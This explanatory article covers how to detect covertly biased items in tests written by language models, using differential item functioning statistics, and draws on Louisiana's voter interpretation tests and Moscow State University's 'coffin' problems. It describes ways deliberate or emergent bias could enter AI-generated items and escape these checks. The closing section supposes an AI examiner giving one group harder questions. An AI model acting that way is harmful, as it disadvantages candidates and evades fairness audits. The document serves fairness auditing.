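# Detecting covertly biased items when AI systems write tests and screening assessments

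## What a biased item is and how differential item functioning is measured

A test question can put a group at a disadvantage without mentioning that group. For example, a general skills test might include an inoffensive question that asks for the main point of a short passage about a naval exercise, which any good reader can answer. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) reports, from years of results at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test publisher, that questions on military topics tend to be harder for women than for men with matching scores. ETS therefore keeps such questions out of its general skills tests, though an American history test still has to ask about wars.

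Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis is the standard way to find questions like this one in psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits. It compares how often people from different groups answer a question correctly when their overall scores suggest they are equally able. American test publishers made it routine after the Golden Rule lawsuit of the 1980s over an insurance licensing exam. Language models can now write tens of thousands of exam questions in a few weeks, and DIF analysis is the obvious method to try for finding hidden bias in them. How well it works depends on what it compares and how many answers it needs.

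### Impact, DIF and item bias

An *item* is one question or task in a test, interview or questionnaire, together with its scoring rule. The definition includes the scoring rule because a bad answer key makes an item unfair even when the question is fair. The *construct* is the ability or trait that the test should measure. In a comparison between groups, the *focal group* is the one that may be at a disadvantage, and the *reference group* is the one it is compared with. At ETS, the focal group is generally women or a racial or ethnic minority, and the reference group is men or white test-takers.

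*Impact* is the difference between groups in scores or in the share answering correctly, whatever its cause. If 60% of the reference group and 50% of the focal group get an item right, the impact is ten percentage points. Impact alone does not prove bias, because the groups may differ in the construct being measured. If fewer focal students have taken an algebra course, an unbiased algebra item will show a gap, so an algebra item with no gap might need review. The unequal schooling may well be unjust, but changing the item would not fix it.

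A short formula separates the two possibilities. If k stands for a band of ability, then for any group G

P(right | G) = Σ P(right | band k, G) × P(band k | G)

A group's overall success rate on an item is the sum, across bands, of its success rate in each band multiplied by the share of the group in that band. Impact can come from either factor, but DIF concerns only the success rates. An item shows DIF when the chance of a right answer differs between reference and focal members of the same band.

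*Item bias* is narrower still. It is DIF caused by something unrelated to the construct. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men with matching scores do. The question is fair on a licensing test for nurses, if it covers something every nurse ought to know, but it might be unfair on a test of general knowledge for the public. The wording and the DIF statistic could be identical in both cases, so no calculation on the answers can show whether the question is biased, and someone has to say what the test is for.

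### How a language model writes items, and where bias can enter

Bias is *deliberate* when someone builds it in on purpose, and *emergent* when it arises from data, habits or selection rules without anyone intending it. Test-takers' answers look the same either way, so a DIF statistic can't show whether the bias was intended.

Automatic item generation predates language models. In its earlier form, a person writes an *item model*, a template from which a program makes many items. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual terms: "radicals" are the features that change an item's difficulty, and "incidentals" are the features that should not. In a word problem about speed, the numbers and the count of steps would be radicals, while the boat, the river and the rower's name would be incidentals. Items that differ only in incidentals should be interchangeable.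 DIF is one way this expectation can fail, because an incidental such as the boat may change the difficulty for only some people. Incidentals are therefore a good place to hide a bias, since nobody expects them to have an effect.

A language model works from written instructions instead of a template. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, describe a system that wrote English language questions for American school grades 1 to 12. Each request to the model specified the grade, curriculum standard, question type and difficulty. The prompt also included three accepted and three rejected items from earlier rounds, with the reasons for rejection, and ten of the 44,844 correction rules the system had collected from its own past errors. For a multiple-choice question, the model listed likely misconceptions, tied each wrong option to one of them, and drafted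 the item. It then checked its own draft in the role of a hostile reviewer.

A separate language model, the judge, scored the result against more than 100 criteria, and its verdicts were all added to the pool of examples and rules. In the final run, 97.8% of 9,074 items passed, but this is rather weak evidence of fairness. When three judges from other companies rescored a sample, they agreed only weakly with the original judge on which items to accept (a kappa of about 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Chen and colleagues list cultural neutrality as a requirement for a usable item, but no students had answered the questions, so nobody could compare results between groups.

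Another approach is to generate many more items than needed and discard most of them. In *Generate-Then-Validate* (2025), small language models produced 200 multiple-choice questions for each of 41 learning objectives in environmental science, 8,200 in all. A format check left 6,043, a check that the model could pick the right answer with at least 90% confidence left 3,426, and a check against the learning objective left 3,205. Middle-school science teachers then judged a sample of 64. None of the automatic checks tested for differences between groups.

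Deliberate bias could enter at almost any of these points. Whoever writes the prompt can ask for settings that one group knows better, and every resulting question may still test the right standard. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of risks from language models in education, observes that users' prompts largely shape the content. The same person could also give the model slanted examples to imitate, or train it to prefer certain content. Selection is perhaps the least visible route. With 200 candidate items for each objective, a filter could keep the ones that happen to favour a group, even though nobody wrote any of them with that aim.

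Emergent bias can arise at the same points. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) cites earlier findings that representations learned from large bodies of text reproduce stereotypes about gender, race and occupation. The 2025 review of risks describes AI-written teaching stories with gender bias and names that did not fit the culture. These findings are about content, and a stereotyped story does not necessarily make questions about it harder for anyone, so they make emergent DIF plausible but do not show that it occurs.

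Filters can introduce new bias. In the system of Chen and colleagues, the model that reviews fill-in-the-blank items must delete from the answer key any word that changes the register of the sentence. This rule could remove a correct word that one dialect group uses more than others, and pupils in that group would then lose marks for using it. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the item records of a large testing programme to predict whether items would be accepted or rejected, with the aim of making review cheaper. If the programme's reviewers had been quicker to reject items with certain settings, a filter trained this way could reproduce that bias in every new item it screens. Human reviewers at the end of the process may catch some of these problems, but they are reading for content and would probably miss the bias in the naval exercise at the start of this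 section.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the most common DIF statistic in 1959 for studies of disease, and Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer later applied it to test items.

1. Choose a *matching criterion*, the score that decides which test-takers count as equally able. This is usually the total score on the same test.
2. Sort the test-takers into bands by that score. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, a study of American state school tests, use ten bands whose limits divide the reference group into equal tenths.
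3. In each band, count the reference-group members who got the item right (r₁) and wrong (r₀), the focal-group members who got it right (f₁) and wrong (f₀), and everyone in the band (n).
4. Combine the bands into a common odds ratio: α = Σ(r₁f₀ / n) ÷ Σ(r₀f₁ / n).
5. Convert it to the ETS scale: MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln(α).

An α of 1 means that equally able people have the same odds of success in both groups, and MH D-DIF is then zero. If α is above 1, the item favours the reference group and MH D-DIF is negative. The factor 2.35 only converts the result to the units of ETS's item difficulty scale, which has a standard deviation of 4. It equals 4 divided by 1.7, a constant that scales the logistic curve to approximate the normal curve.

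Suppose a test has three score bands, with 100 people from each group in every band.

| Score band | Reference right / wrong | Focal right / wrong | r₁f₀ / n | r₀f₁ / n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 60 | 30 / 70 | 14 | 9 |
| Middle | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 15 | 10 |
| High | 80 / 20 | 70 / 30 | 12 | 7 |
| Sum | | | 41 | 26 |

Here α is 41 ÷ 26, or about 1.58. A reference-group member's odds of success are about 58% higher than those of a focal-group member in the same score band. The natural logarithm of 1.58 is about 0.46, so MH D-DIF is about −1.07.

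Whether −1.07 is a matter for concern depends on its size and on how sure one can be that it is no accident of sampling. ETS sorts items into three categories that take account of both:

- **A (negligible):** MH D-DIF is smaller than 1 in absolute value, or does not differ significantly from zero.
- **C (large):** MH D-DIF is at least 1.5 in absolute value and is also significantly greater than 1 in absolute value.
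- **B (intermediate):** everything else.

An absolute value of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.53 (or its inverse, 0.65), and 1.5 corresponds to about 1.89. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what pupils know, uses nearly identical rules and tests for a difference from zero at the 5% level, according to its *Categorization of Items According to DIF Criteria*.

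The significance conditions need a standard error. The usual formula for the variance of ln(α) is

Σ[(r₁f₀ + αr₀f₁)(r₁ + f₀ + α(r₀ + f₁)) / n²] ÷ 2(Σ r₁f₀ / n)²

For the table above, multiplying the square root of this by 2.35 gives a standard error of about 0.41. The estimate of −1.07 is 2.6 standard errors below zero, so the difference is significant and the item belongs in category B. If the sample were halved to 50 people per group in each band, with the same success rates, MH D-DIF would stay at −1.07 but the standard error would rise to about 0.58. The difference from zero would no longer be significant at the 5% level, and the item would move to category A. An A label can therefore mean either that an item functions alike for both groups or that too few people have answered it to detect a difference.

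An item can have an estimate beyond 1.5 in absolute value and still not qualify for category C. With a standard error of 0.41, an estimate of −1.6 would give a B item, because it is only about one and a half standard errors beyond −1. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples. This is partly because an item whose true value is exactly at the 1.5 threshold will produce an estimate below 1.5 about half the time, however many people take the test.

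A total score that includes unfair items is a doubtful matching criterion for detecting unfair items. ETS therefore runs the analysis twice, as Zieky describes. It removes items that show elevated DIF in the first run from the matching score, then uses the cleaned score in the second. Zwick found that this refinement improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced between the groups. She advises using it when the likely pattern is unknown. Refinement offers much less protection when a large share of the items favor the same group.

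The odds ratio above applies only to items scored right or wrong, but many tasks in interviews and work samples earn partial credit. For items with three or more score levels, Maeda and Lu take the difference between the focal and reference groups' average item scores in each band, weight it by the number of focal-group members there, and divide the total by the pooled standard deviation of the item scores. Values of at least 0.17 count as intermediate and values of at least 0.25 as large, if they differ significantly from zero.

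### The same gap without DIF

In the worked example, 180 of 300 reference-group members (60%) and 150 of 300 focal-group members (50%) got the item right, so the impact was ten percentage points. Another item can have the same impact and no DIF.

| Score band | Reference right / total | Focal right / total | Success rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 100 | 72 / 180 | 40% |
| Middle | 60 / 100 | 54 / 90 | 60% |
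| High | 80 / 100 | 24 / 30 | 80% |
| All | 180 / 300 (60%) | 150 / 300 (50%) | |

The groups do equally well within every band, so α is exactly 1 and MH D-DIF is 0. The overall gap arises only because the groups are distributed differently across the bands, with 30 focal-group members in the top band and 100 from the reference group. A journalist or a court that saw only the bottom row could not tell this item from the earlier one.

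Finding no DIF shows only that an item is unbiased relative to the matching score. If that total score understates what focal-group members can do, people in the same score band are not equally able, and the analysis compares them as if they were. Test publishers therefore rely on separate evidence that the total score measures what it should, because DIF analysis cannot supply it.

### DIF that changes with ability

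The item in the first table disadvantages the focal group by about the same amount in every band (the odds ratios are 1.56, 1.50 and 1.71), a pattern called *uniform* DIF. In *non-uniform* DIF, the size of the advantage depends on ability, and the advantage can even switch from one group to the other. Suppose reference-group success rates are again 40%, 60% and 80%, but focal-group rates are 30%, 60% and 90%. Weak test-takers from the focal group then do worse than reference-group test-takers of the same ability, while strong ones do better. With 100 people per group in each band, the two sums in the Mantel-Haenszel formula both come to 30, so alpha is 1, MH D-DIF is 0, and the item is classified as category A despite these differences.

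The example is extreme, but the weakness is well known. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) notes that the Mantel-Haenszel method was never designed for DIF that varies across ability levels, and compares it with a more general method that Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers had introduced in 1990. This is logistic regression, which models the chance p of a right answer as

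ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁T + β₂G + β₃TG

T is the total score, and G marks the group (for example, 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group). If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, only the score matters and there is no DIF. If only β₂ differs from zero, one group has a constant advantage on the log-odds scale, which is uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the group effect depends on the score, and the DIF is non-uniform.

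To test for either kind of DIF, an analyst fits the model with and without the relevant term and compares how well the two versions fit the data. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, describes the likelihood-ratio version of the test. Its statistic is −2 ln(L₀ / L₁), where L₀ and L₁ are the likelihoods of the answers under the smaller and larger models. Without DIF, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution, so for a single extra term a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the crossing item above, with the bands numbered 1 to 3 as the score, β₃ is about 0.59, some 2.4 standard errors from zero, so logistic regression detects the item even though its Mantel-Haenszel statistic is exactly zero.

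An analyst can also test β₂ and β₃ together, as Swaminathan and Rogers first proposed. In Paek's simulations, separate tests had detection rates that were on average between one and five percentage points higher, and he recommends starting with the test for non-uniform DIF. For uniform DIF, the choice between logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel matters little, since one form of the logistic regression test is almost the same as the Mantel-Haenszel test.

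Non-uniform differential item functioning matters for covert bias because an item can disadvantage strong focal-group candidates and help weak ones while its Mantel-Haenszel value stays near zero. A selective employer or university cares mostly about candidates near its cut-off, so such an item could change who gets in.

### How many answers the method needs

Maeda and Lu say each item requires hundreds, if not thousands, of examinees per group. Paek's simulations give a better idea of what happens with fewer. He generated answers to a 41-item test from two groups of equal size, with the focal group half a standard deviation lower in ability, and repeated each condition 1,000 times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the likelihood-ratio test found the DIF. The column headings give the average gap in the chance of a right answer between equally able members of the two groups.

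| People per group | Uniform, 5.6 points | Uniform, 10 points | Non-uniform, 5.2 points | Non-uniform, 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 39% | 16% | 32% |
| 200 | 30% | 65% | 28% | 54% |
| 300 | 39% | 80% | 36% | 71% |
| 400 | 46% | 90% | 50% | 84% |
| 500 | 55% | 95% | 58% | 89% |

Paek suggests at least 300 people per group to detect large differential item functioning (DIF) more than 70% of the time. Even with 500 per group, a gap of five or six points is missed nearly half the time. These figures come from simulated data that fit a mathematical model neatly, and DIF is probably harder to detect in real tests.

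In the same simulations, the tests also falsely flagged 5–6% of items that had no DIF, about what a 5% significance level implies. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing company ACT, concludes that when only about 5% of a test's items are flagged, a good part of those flags could be errors. It adds that a higher threshold would remove false flags but would also miss real ones.

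Large DIF seems to be rare in carefully written tests. Maeda and Lu analysed 42,176 English and mathematics items for grades 3 to 11. On average, more than 1,300 girls and 1,300 boys answered each item. DIF values of 1 or more in absolute size favoured boys in 2.7% of the items and girls in 3.3%. Values of 1.5 or more favoured boys in 0.6% and girls in another 0.6%. People wrote these items under fairness guidelines, so the figures are a benchmark for AI-written items but don't show how often those items have large DIF.

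Collecting enough answers becomes difficult when a model writes thousands of items. In the tests that Maeda and Lu studied, each pupil answered up to ten unscored trial items alongside the real ones. At ten per pupil, it would take about 540,000 pupils to give each of the 9,074 items from Chen and colleagues' final run to 300 members of each of two groups. That would cover one comparison, such as girls with boys. A comparison involving a group that makes up a twentieth of the population would need several times as many pupils. A developer who cannot find that many people has to test fewer items, accept weaker detection, or judge the items without any answers.

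### Why people review the flagged items

The Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB), which runs licensing exams for social workers in North America, removes any item that shows DIF in a trial before it can count towards a score, according to its *DIF vs. DTF*. ETS and NAEP usually don't delete flagged items automatically, mainly because an item can be flagged for reasons other than bias.

Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Matching people on the total score mostly matches them on algebra. If the groups differ in geometry skill, the geometry questions will show differential item functioning although nothing is wrong with them, and deleting them would leave a test that no longer covers geometry. Maeda and Lu make the same point about smaller topics deliberately included in a test plan.

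ETS allows a C item in a test only if the test plan cannot be met without it. The person who selects the item has to document why, an independent reviewer has to confirm the need, and someone has to justify the view that performance on the item is not unfairly related to group membership. Otherwise, test assemblers prefer A items, then the B items with the smallest values. If adequate data first become available after the exam, reviewers examine every C item before ETS reports any scores and remove from scoring those that may be unfair. These reviewers must not have worked on the test before, since people may be too lenient with questions they chose. Outsiders also take part. At NAEP, a committee of test developers and subject specialists likewise decides whether a C item is biased.

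This arrangement relies heavily on reviewers to explain why an item was flagged, and Maeda and Lu warn that the source of DIF is often hard to identify. This is a weakness when the bias is covert, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with the wording may reasonably conclude that the flag arose by chance or reflected a true difference in skill.

Items with DIF can sometimes be repaired. In *Revising SAT-Verbal Items to Eliminate Differential Item Functioning*, Curley and Schmitt (1993) took 23 verbal questions with extreme DIF from the SAT, the American college admission test, rewrote them systematically, and gave them to test-takers again. Such an experiment can provide evidence about the cause of DIF that reading an item cannot. If changing a question's setting removes the DIF without changing the skill being tested, the setting was probably the cause.

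Reviewers also have to consider the test as a whole. The textbook chapter *Differential Item Functioning* notes that the effects of biased items can partly cancel out in the total score if the items favour different groups, or add up if they favour the same one. ASWB expects that it would remove far fewer items than it does now if it judged them only by their combined effect. Items that favour the same group are more worrying for covert bias, because thirty items that each fall just short of category B would all be labelled A but could together move a total score by a point or more.

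## Exams built to exclude: Southern voter literacy tests and Moscow State University's oral examination

DIF analysis assumes that both groups answer the same items and that one scoring rule applies to everyone. The people who ran two twentieth-century exams deliberately broke both assumptions. Voting officials in Louisiana used a test about the constitution to keep Black citizens off the electoral rolls, and examiners at Moscow State University used an oral mathematics exam to turn away Jewish applicants. The bias in both exams came mostly from who received which question and how examiners marked the answers, rather than from the wording of the questions.

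### Louisiana's interpretation test

From the 1890s, several Southern states made people pass tests of literacy or "understanding" before they could register to vote. Louisiana at first used a "grandfather clause", which exempted men who could vote before 1867, and their sons and grandsons, from the state's new requirements. Black men in Louisiana could not vote before then. After the Supreme Court struck down a similar Oklahoma clause in 1915, Louisiana adopted a different rule in 1921 that required applicants to give "a reasonable interpretation" of any clause in the state or federal constitution.

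Louisiana registrars ignored the test for three decades because only white people could vote in the Democratic primaries, the only elections that mattered in the state. After the U.S. Supreme Court ended white primaries in 1944, the Black share of registered voters rose from 0.2% to about 15% by March 1956, according to *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), the Court's decision that ended the test. Registrars in at least 21 of the state's 64 parishes (counties) began using the test from the mid-1950s onward.

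One of the clauses reads "The people have the right peaceably to assemble." The registrar rejected an applicant's explanation that people may belong to any group, club or organisation they choose as long as it is within the law. This is one of many examples in *United States of America v. State of Louisiana* (Wisdom, 1963), the trial court's opinion in the same case. Judge Wisdom also stressed that the test did not measure literacy. Applicants showed that they could read and write by filling in a form, and until 1960 the state registered illiterate people too.

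According to the federal government's 1964 brief in *State of Louisiana v. United States of America*, registrars controlled nearly everything about the test. Some tested only the people they had doubts about. The Red River Parish registrar ordinarily used two sections of the constitution, while the Webster Parish registrar opened the book at random. In some parishes, applicants had to interpret one section out of three, and in others two or all three. Some registrars explained difficult words or lent a dictionary, and others refused. The Louisiana constitution alone had 443 sections, including one on the taxation of railway rolling stock, so a registrar who wanted a hard item could always find one.

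### Who got which card

The clearest evidence comes from parishes that used printed cards, because the cards left a record of who got which card. In Plaquemines Parish, the two easiest of the 25 cards contained clauses on freedom of speech and religion. In 1959, 96% of the 1,586 white applicants got one of those two cards, and no Black applicant did.

Red River Parish briefly used printed forms in 1957. One fairly simple form went to 87.4% of white applicants and 5% of Black applicants. A harder one, with clauses on self-incrimination and ex post facto laws (laws that punish acts committed before the law existed), went to 36.4% of Black applicants and 2.5% of white applicants.

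Assignment like this can produce a large gap from items that are fair in themselves. Suppose that the two groups in Red River were equally able, and that everyone had the same chance of passing a given form. A group's overall pass rate would then be

P(pass | G) = Σ P(pass | form) × P(form | G)

The table combines the real shares with invented pass rates.

| Form | Share of white applicants | Share of Black applicants | Assumed pass rate, both groups |
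|---|---|---|---|
| Simple form | 87.4% | 5.0% | 95% |
| Harder form | 2.5% | 36.4% | 30% |
| All other forms | 10.1% | 58.6% | 60% |
| Resulting overall pass rate | 90% | 51% | |

The gap is 39 points, yet no form has any DIF, so an analyst who examined the forms one at a time would clear them all. Comparing the two columns of shares reveals the problem without marks or ability scores.

### Help and marking

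Registrars also gave white applicants the answers. In Plaquemines the district attorney, Leander Perez, supplied both the cards and model interpretations. When white applicants there interpreted the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states and the people, 30 of 31 on one day in January 1956 wrote "States rights". On a day in September 1958 all 12 wrote almost the same much longer sentence, and in October 1959 another 12 gave matching answers of intermediate length. People working alone would not have matched each other so closely on each occasion, with the shared wording changing between occasions. No one could have detected the coaching from the marks, because the registrar had accepted every answer.

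Marking was just as uneven. One registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" from a white applicant as an interpretation of the free speech clause. A Black schoolteacher in Bienville Parish had to interpret the clause on rolling stock, and explained that the tax could not exceed 40 mills on the dollar (4%) if the owner lived outside the state. The registrar said this was incorrect. In Ouachita Parish, a registrar told a Black beautician that her answer was right but not worded the way the registrar wanted.

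The test produced no total score to use as a matching criterion, so the courts in effect used schooling instead. In Webster Parish, the Black applicants who failed included three school principals, four teachers and a dentist, while white people with as little as a second-grade education registered without taking the test. Although schooling is a crude measure of the ability to interpret a constitution, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the better-schooled applicants doing far worse.

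Failure rates alone would have been weaker evidence. In Ouachita between 1956 and 1962, 493 of 1,312 Black applicants failed the test (38%), compared with 53 of 11,608 white applicants (0.5%). This gap is impact, and officials could have blamed it on the state's very unequal schooling.

The government established intent from documents and testimony; none of these numbers could prove it. At state-sponsored meetings in 1958 and 1959, a legislative committee set up to preserve segregation gave registrars 24 test cards. Its counsel told them that the test measured "native intelligence" and that most Black applicants would fail it if registrars applied it fairly. A former registrar testified that the committee's chairman had wanted her to "pull those hard cards on colored people".

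### The ruling and the Voting Rights Act

The Supreme Court struck the test down in 1965, calling it "not a test, but a trap". It objected mainly to the registrars' uncontrolled power to choose the passage and mark the answer. In the 21 parishes, the number of registered Black voters had fallen from 25,361 to 10,351 while white registration increased.

In August 1962, while the case was pending, Louisiana replaced the old test with a multiple-choice test on government. Each applicant drew one of ten cards and had to answer four of its six questions correctly. On paper, registrars no longer controlled which questions an applicant got or how the answers were marked. The Court still upheld an order that stopped the 21 parishes from using the new test on people who had been eligible to register under the old one, unless every voter registered again. Most white residents had already registered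 on much easier terms and would never have had to take the new test. An item analysis would have missed this advantage, because the people who had it did not take the test.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended tests in the areas it covered, without trying to separate fair ones from unfair ones, and allowed federal examiners to register voters there. To reinstate its test, a local government had to prove in court that it had not used one during the previous five years with the purpose or effect of denying the vote on account of race. This put the burden of proof on the side that ran the test and held whatever records existed. In 1970 Congress banned literacy tests in every state for five years, as the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reported in 1971.

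The Supreme Court upheld the Voting Rights Act in 1966. By then, courts had found discrimination in all 26 cases from Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi that had reached final judgment, according to the opinion in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, reproduced by Milestone Documents.

### The unverified "brain-teaser" test

Many people know Louisiana's test from a different document, a set of trick instructions such as "Spell backwards, forwards", supposedly from 1964. There is no good evidence that the state used it. In Slate's *Louisiana literacy test update the hunt for the original document* (2013), a reporter traced the circulating copies and found no original. The claim that Louisiana used it rested on Jeff Schwartz, a former civil rights volunteer, who had found the text on what he remembered as an educational website and recognised it as the test he had seen in two parishes in 1964. An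 archivist at Tulane University suspected a hoax, according to History News Network's *La. voter registration test is mystery for historians*. The civil rights website that had helped spread the document later removed it because its editors could not corroborate it, according to a note in Civil Rights Movement Veterans' *Louisiana Voter Application and Literacy Tests (c. 1963)*.

Hughes (2013), of the Jim Crow Museum, argues that tests differed so much, even from voter to voter, that nobody can verify any of them. This seems too pessimistic for Louisiana, where the court record included the interpretation cards and the multiple-choice cards of 1962. A registrar may have used something else in 1964, but the brain-teaser is too doubtful to serve as evidence. It is also a misleading example, because its unfairness is obvious, whereas most of the documented clauses look ordinary.

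### The "coffin" problems at Moscow State University

In Moscow the examiners were mathematicians, and they disguised their items more carefully. The university's faculty of mechanics and mathematics, the Mekh-mat, was the country's most prestigious place to study mathematics. Shen (1994), in *Entrance Examinations to the Mekh-mat*, writes that a programme to exclude Jews and other "undesirables" was fully under way by 1973 and lasted until 1989 or 1990. Shen entered the Mekh-mat in 1974 and later taught in specialist mathematics schools.

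Applicants took written and oral exams in mathematics and an oral exam in physics, and wrote a composition. The written mathematics exam had a few simple problems and one or two very involved ones, and most people scored 2 or 3 out of 5. Shen calls this exam almost totally uninformative, so admission depended heavily on the oral exam.

An ordinary oral problem was to show that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for any prime p ≥ 5. A well-prepared pupil can do this in two lines. The expression equals (p − 1)(p + 1), the product of two consecutive even numbers, so it is divisible by 8. One of those two numbers is also divisible by 3, since p is not.

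Unwanted applicants got what Shen calls "murderous" problems, at the level of the national mathematics olympiad. One was to find the shortest distance between two circles drawn on neighbouring faces of a cube. At the 1985 All-Union Olympiad, 6 contestants solved it, 3 partly solved it and 91 did not. Two Mekh-mat examiners used it the following year.

These problems were also called "coffins". *Jewish Problems* (Khovanova and Radul, 2011) presents 21 that have short, elementary solutions but are very hard to solve. The short solutions protected the examiners from complaints. An applicant given an impossible or very advanced problem would have had grounds to complain, but an examiner who could show a few lines of simple mathematics could argue that a good candidate would have found them. Other coffins were ambiguous, simply hard, or based on impossible premises.

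Khovanova first saw the problems in 1975, when she was training for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Valera Senderov, a mathematics teacher, brought the Soviet team a list that he and his friends had collected, hoping to teach the solutions to future applicants. The eight team members solved half of the problems in a month, though they also had other work. Applicants had to solve them one after another during the exam until they failed one.

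One of the 21 problems is to find every function F on the real numbers for which

F(x) − F(y) ≤ (x − y)²

for all x and y. It looks as though many functions might qualify, but the solution takes four steps:

1. The condition holds for every pair of numbers, so x and y can swap places. The difference between F(x) and F(y) is therefore at most (x − y)² in either direction: |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ (x − y)².
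2. Divide both sides by |x − y|. The slope of the line between any two points on the graph is at most |x − y| in absolute value.
3. As y approaches x, this limit shrinks to zero. The derivative of F is therefore zero everywhere, and F must be constant.
4. Every constant function qualifies, because 0 ≤ (x − y)² always holds.

In the comments under Khovanova's blog post *Jewish Problems*, one reader doubted that the entrance exam allowed derivatives, and another gave a proof without them by dividing the interval between two points a distance m apart into n equal steps. F can change by at most (m/n)² over each step, so it can change by at most n × (m/n)² = m²/n over the whole interval. If m is 1, this limit is 0.1 for ten steps and 0.001 for a thousand. Since n can be arbitrarily large, F cannot change at all.

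The problem seems much easier to someone who knows the trick. Khovanova and Radul think the whole collection looks easier now than it did thirty years earlier, because the ideas have spread. A reviewer who reads such an item alongside its solution would probably underestimate how hard it was for a 17-year-old at the time, and an appeals panel could have made the same mistake.

### How examiners separated and graded applicants

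Examiners seem to have used surnames and family background to identify Jewish applicants. Edward Frenkel, who applied in 1984, had a passport listing him as an ethnic Russian, but his surname revealed that his father was Jewish. By his account, reported in Tablet magazine, other examiners ignored him until two special examiners came to question him. They rejected his definition of a circle as the set of points equidistant from a point, because he had not said "all points". They also stopped him before he had written out his solutions, then failed him partly because the solutions were incomplete. The mathematician Efim Zelmanov told Tablet that at his own entrance exam, the committee took the Jewish applicants into a separate room and gave them olympiad problems.

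Shen gives similar examples of grading. In 1980 an applicant got no credit for solving an equation because he wrote "x = 1 or x = 2" instead of the expected "x = 1; 2". In 1988 examiners rejected another definition of a circle because it did not rule out a radius of zero, though the textbook's did not either. Applicants had one hour to appeal after an oral exam, and the university did not let their parents or teachers see the papers.

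Shen also describes two attempts, in 1980 and 1984, to help very capable applicants through private contacts. In one case the intermediaries convinced the admissions committee that the applicant was not Jewish and only had a Jewish-sounding name. This would have been pointless if the examiners had cared only about mathematics.

The best figures are from 1979. Senderov and B. I. Kanevskii collected data on graduates of six mathematical schools who intended to apply to the Mekh-mat, and on applicants to two other leading institutes, MIFI and MFTI.

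| Institution | Admitted, no Jewish parent or grandparent | Admitted, at least one Jewish parent or grandparent |
|---|---|---|
| Mekh-mat | 40 of 47 (85%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| MIFI | 26 of 54 (48%) | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| MFTI | 39 of 53 (74%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |

Olympiad results are a measure of ability that the examiners did not control. In the Mekh-mat sample, 26 of the 40 pupils with Jewish family had won olympiad prizes, compared with 14 of the other 47. Shen does not give individual results, but the totals show that at most 6 of the 26 prize-winners with Jewish family got in (23%). In the other group, 40 pupils got in and at most 14 of them were prize-winners, so at least 26 of the 33 pupils without a prize got in (79%).

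The compilers were campaigning against the policy and their sample came from a few schools, but the gap is far too large to be an accident of sampling. Readers cannot tell from the totals which exam caused it. Zelmanov, for example, got a 4 out of 5 for his olympiad problems, and the committee then failed his composition.

### Why nobody could have computed DIF in Moscow

Even with every mark from the oral exam, an analyst could not have used the Mantel-Haenszel formula or logistic regression to test for bias in a coffin that only Jewish applicants received. The reference-group counts r₁ and r₀ would be zero in every score band. Every term in the Mantel-Haenszel sums is multiplied by one of these counts, so α would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. In logistic regression, everyone who answered the item would have the same value of G, so the data could not separate the group effect β₂ from the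 constant β₀. Both methods also fail for an ordinary problem that only the favoured group received. More applicants would not have helped, because one of the groups would still have had no answers.

There was also no usable criterion for matching applicants by ability. Oral marks were not comparable, because a 3 on olympiad problems does not represent the same ability as a 3 on ordinary ones. Everyone took the same written paper, so an analyst could in principle have matched applicants on their written marks and treated the whole oral exam as a single item. But most of those marks were 2s and 3s, and Shen reports that graders sometimes invented flaws, so the matching would have been poor.

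The bias came from giving coffins to only some applicants. If examiners had given a coffin to everybody, it might well have shown little DIF, since nearly everyone would have failed it. It would still have been a bad item, because it would not have separated most good candidates from weak ones, but it would not have favoured either group.

### What would have exposed each scheme

A record of which item each person received would have exposed much of both schemes. In Louisiana, such records existed only where registrars used written cards. Most registrars gave the test orally and kept few or no notes. In Moscow, Senderov and his friends had to collect the problems themselves, and Shen's published list includes the examiners' names and the years.

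Records of assignment show that two groups received different items, but not which items were harder. The harder item is fairly obvious when one card is about free speech and another about ex post facto laws, but much less so with coffins, which examiners chose partly because their solutions looked simple. Giving the same items to the favoured group shows how hard they are. The 1985 olympiad and the Soviet team's month of work did this by accident, and in both cases very strong pupils usually failed. Drawing items by lot, as Louisiana's 1962 test did, is better still, because each item then gets answers from both groups and DIF analysis becomes possible.

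Blind regrading means a second marker scores the answers without knowing who gave them. It would probably have reversed the decisions on rolling stock and on "x = 1 or x = 2", and failed "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". It would have done little about the coffins, because a second marker would also have found those problems unsolved. A second marker would also have passed the coached answers in Plaquemines, since only comparing the answers with one another could expose them. For an oral exam, the second marker needs a recording of the whole session, because written notes would not show that an examiner had stopped Frenkel before he could finish.

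Even together, these checks would have missed the white applicants in Webster Parish whom officials excused from the test. To find them, an auditor needs a list of everyone who applied.

### When an AI examiner picks the questions

An AI system that chooses questions for each candidate, as some AI interviewers do, has much the same discretion as a registrar with a stack of cards. Checking its question bank for DIF is not enough, because it could still give one group the harder questions more often. If it writes a new question for every candidate, then, as in Moscow, only one person answers each question and DIF cannot be calculated.

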